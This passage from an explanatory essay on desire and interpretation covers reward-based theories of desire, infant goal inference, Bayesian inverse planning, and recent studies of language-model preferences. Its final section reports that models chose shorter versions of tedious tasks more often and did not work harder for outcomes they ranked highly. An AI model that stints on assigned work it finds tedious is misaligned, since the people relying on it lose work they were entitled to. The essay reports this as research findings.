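Pober objects that Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the wrong states of the reward system. They choose the states that determine r in the earlier formula for learning from reward, which is the reward a person receives. Pober instead chooses the states that determine V, the reward the person expects. Pober's example is Marge, who finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them to be polite, and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, because her reward system was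 always ready to treat them as a reward. It is more natural to say that she started to want them after she tried them.

The choice matters most for addiction, in which V for the drug stays well above r. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that addictive behavior comes from a bad prediction rather than a basic desire. On Pober's theory, the addict does want the drug. A scan that measured both V and r would not settle this dispute, which is about which state should be called a "desire." But neither side has to say whether anyone ought to want drugs or frog legs.

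### Infants and efficient action

We begin interpreting other people very early, and most of us never see inside their brains. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block. Sometimes the small circle then went straight to the large one, and sometimes it made the same jump with nothing in the way. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new, straight path, even though infants usually look longer at something new.

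A second group had seen the same jumps with the block out of the way. These infants showed no such difference, so the first group was not just reacting to the jumping itself. Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect an agent to take the most efficient route to its goal. An infant who assumes this can work out the goal from the action and the obstacles, or predict the action from the goal.

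In a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, 14-month-olds watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 percent of the infants later copied her. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21 percent did, perhaps because they assumed she would otherwise have used her hands. Markus Paulus and colleagues later suggested a simpler explanation. An infant has to lean on its hands to touch a lamp with its head, so it may find the movement easier to copy from an adult whose hands are on the table. The animation is better evidence that infants expect efficient action, since they can't match a circle's movements to their own bodies.

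Reaching a large circle is not an especially good goal. The infants seem to have attributed it because it made sense of the jump, without needing any view about what circles ought to want.

### Inferring a goal with Bayes's rule

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the same idea into a mathematical model in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They showed adults a figure moving through a maze that contained several possible goals, and asked at various points how likely each goal was. Their model calculated how an agent with each goal would probably move, then used Bayes's rule to estimate the likelihood of each goal from the figure's movements. Its estimates closely matched the adults' judgments.

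Bayes's rule says:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

To infer an agent's goal from its actions, we need to know how likely each action is given each goal. The noisy rationality model assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where value is how well the action serves the goal and β is how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is negative, it tends to choose whatever serves its goal worst.

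Suppose Karl comes to a fork in the road. An eel stall is on the left and a sandwich stall is on the right, and we think it equally likely that he wants either. Turning toward what he wants has a value of 1, and turning away from it has a value of 0. We set β to 2. If Karl wants eel, the probability that he turns left is:

exp(2 × 1) / (exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

If Karl wants a sandwich, the probability that he turns left is about 0.12. When he turns left, the probability that he wants eel rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. If he turns left again the next day, it rises to about 0.98.

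If β is −2 and everything else stays the same, a Karl who wants eel will turn left with a probability of only 0.12, so seeing him turn left lowers the probability that he wants eel from 0.5 to 0.12. The same turn led us to the opposite conclusion when β was 2. If we had no idea whether β was 2 or −2, we would stay at 0.5 however often he turned left. If we were 99 percent sure that it was 2, we could never become more than 99 percent sure that he wanted eel, because our confidence about his goal can't exceed our confidence that he acts for his goals and not against them.

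### Whether the assumption is a norm

One answer is that the assumption is an ordinary generalization about agents, which we can test by giving people a goal and seeing how well they pursue it. If we promise Karl a prize for reaching the eel stall and he turns the right way on 88 days out of 100, his β is about 2. Psychologists do something similar when they time how long people persist with anagrams, some of which have no solution. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to AI by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal researchers give it. This answer would suit Fodor and Lepore, who think that how rational a creature is can only be a question of fact.

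But as with Smith's mistakes over chocolate, we can't count Karl's wrong turns unless we know that he wants the prize. We could ask him or watch his face when he wins, but then we would be assuming that he answers sincerely or smiles when he gets what he wants. These assumptions can support one another, as the mink's cortisol supported the evidence from their pushing, but we can't test all of them at once.

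The other answer is that no test could show that agents in general act against their desires. A Karl who wants eel and has a β of −2 would fit everything we see, as would the reversed Smith who longs for hives. Lewis could say that this description is mistaken, because his rationalization principle is part of what we mean by "want."

Both answers seem partly right. The meaning of "want" may guarantee that desires *tend* to lead to actions that serve them, but we can't infer from it that Karl's β is 2. If β were 0.2, one left turn would raise the probability that he wants eel only from 0.5 to 0.55. So we have to learn from experience how strong his turns are as evidence. We also have to learn where he is unreliable, since he may be able to find any stall in town and still be very bad at saving money to spend there.

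It is also doubtful that the part that is true by definition is normative. The most common theory of desire refers only to what someone is disposed to do, not to what they ought to do. An interpreter may add that people *ought* to take the means to their ends, but the calculation about Karl works just as well without that assumption.

### Norms of action and norms of basic desire

Even if we treat the assumption as a norm, it concerns how desires and actions should fit together, not which basic desires anyone should have. If we replaced the eel stall with a pile of mud and Karl turned toward it every day, we would use the same formula to conclude that he wanted the mud. We did not use the separate assumption that people ought to want what is good for them.

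Adding such a rule can make the inference worse. If a friend of Jones, the successful writer, decided that nobody with so much to live for could want to die, the friend would assign a probability of 0 to Jones wanting to die. Bayes's rule would then keep that probability at 0 whatever Jones did.

An interpreter still has to start with some probabilities. If only one customer in 20 prefers eel, we should start with a probability of 0.05 that a given customer does, instead of 0.5. One left turn would raise that to about 0.28, and three in a row would raise it above 0.95. We can base these starting probabilities on how common a desire is, so they need not reflect anyone's opinion of eel. However, frequencies can't rule out the cruel Karl, and for that we still need something like Lewis's preference for reasonable attitudes.

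An interpreter using Bayes's rule can also choose only among the goals she has thought of. If she saw Brown drive into the desert, she might consider gambling, sunshine and visiting relatives, and confidently settle on one of them. It would not occur to her that he was looking for spiders until she saw him get out and look under rocks.

### Measuring preferences in language models

Researchers now use similar methods on language models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them start on whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a certain number of items or twice as many. When tedious and creative work required the same amount of writing, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference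 was larger in more capable models.

Nearly all the models also preferred "leisure" questions to questions that real people had asked. The leisure questions invited the sort of thing the models wrote when they were free to write anything. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work. So we could not have predicted these preferences from what the developers wanted.

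But the choices were not entirely consistent. Some models' choices depended strongly on whether an option came first or second. In the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models were so biased that, given two equally attractive options, they would have chosen the one in their favored position at least about 76 percent of the time. More capable models less often had circular preferences, in which they preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

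Most researchers treat such cycles as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of several rankings often explained the cycles better. If they are right, a single ranking of a model's preferences may be an average of several rankings that matches none of them.

The wording of a prompt can also activate or suppress a preference, according to *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026). Prompts with words about deciding or judging brought out stronger preferences than prompts with aesthetic or psychological words. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones. People who will cross town to save $10 on groceries but not on a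 computer are inconsistent too, so inconsistency does not prove that a model has no desires. But a preference measured with one prompt may tell us little about what the model will do with another.

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and usually picks tokens with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that when a model has to answer with a single token, its choices exactly follow the exponential formula that economists use to model noisy choice, with the scores serving as utilities. But the formula would fit just as well if the model had merely learned to answer "A" to everything, so the fit is no evidence that the model is pursuing a goal.

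The experiment closest to the mink's weighted doors is in Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had left out when fitting them. The models then did four writing tasks, one of which was an essay, as entries in a competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low, and judges compared the two without knowing which was which.

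The judges preferred the entry for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort beat entries written without one 76.8 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not reveal desires that motivate the models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal.

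This is good evidence that an agent can choose an outcome without working for it, but it does not show that the models were indifferent to the outcomes, because they may not have believed the promise. An entry for a harmful cause beat an entry with no cause only 40.5 percent of the time, so the models did respond to some of the information about the sponsor, though training may have taught them to react badly to harmful text whether or not they believe it. The mink could swim in the pool each time they pushed open the door, so they had good reason to expect water behind it, but the models' only evidence was a sentence in a prompt. A model that gave that sentence no credence had no reason to write a better essay, however much it wanted the lives saved.
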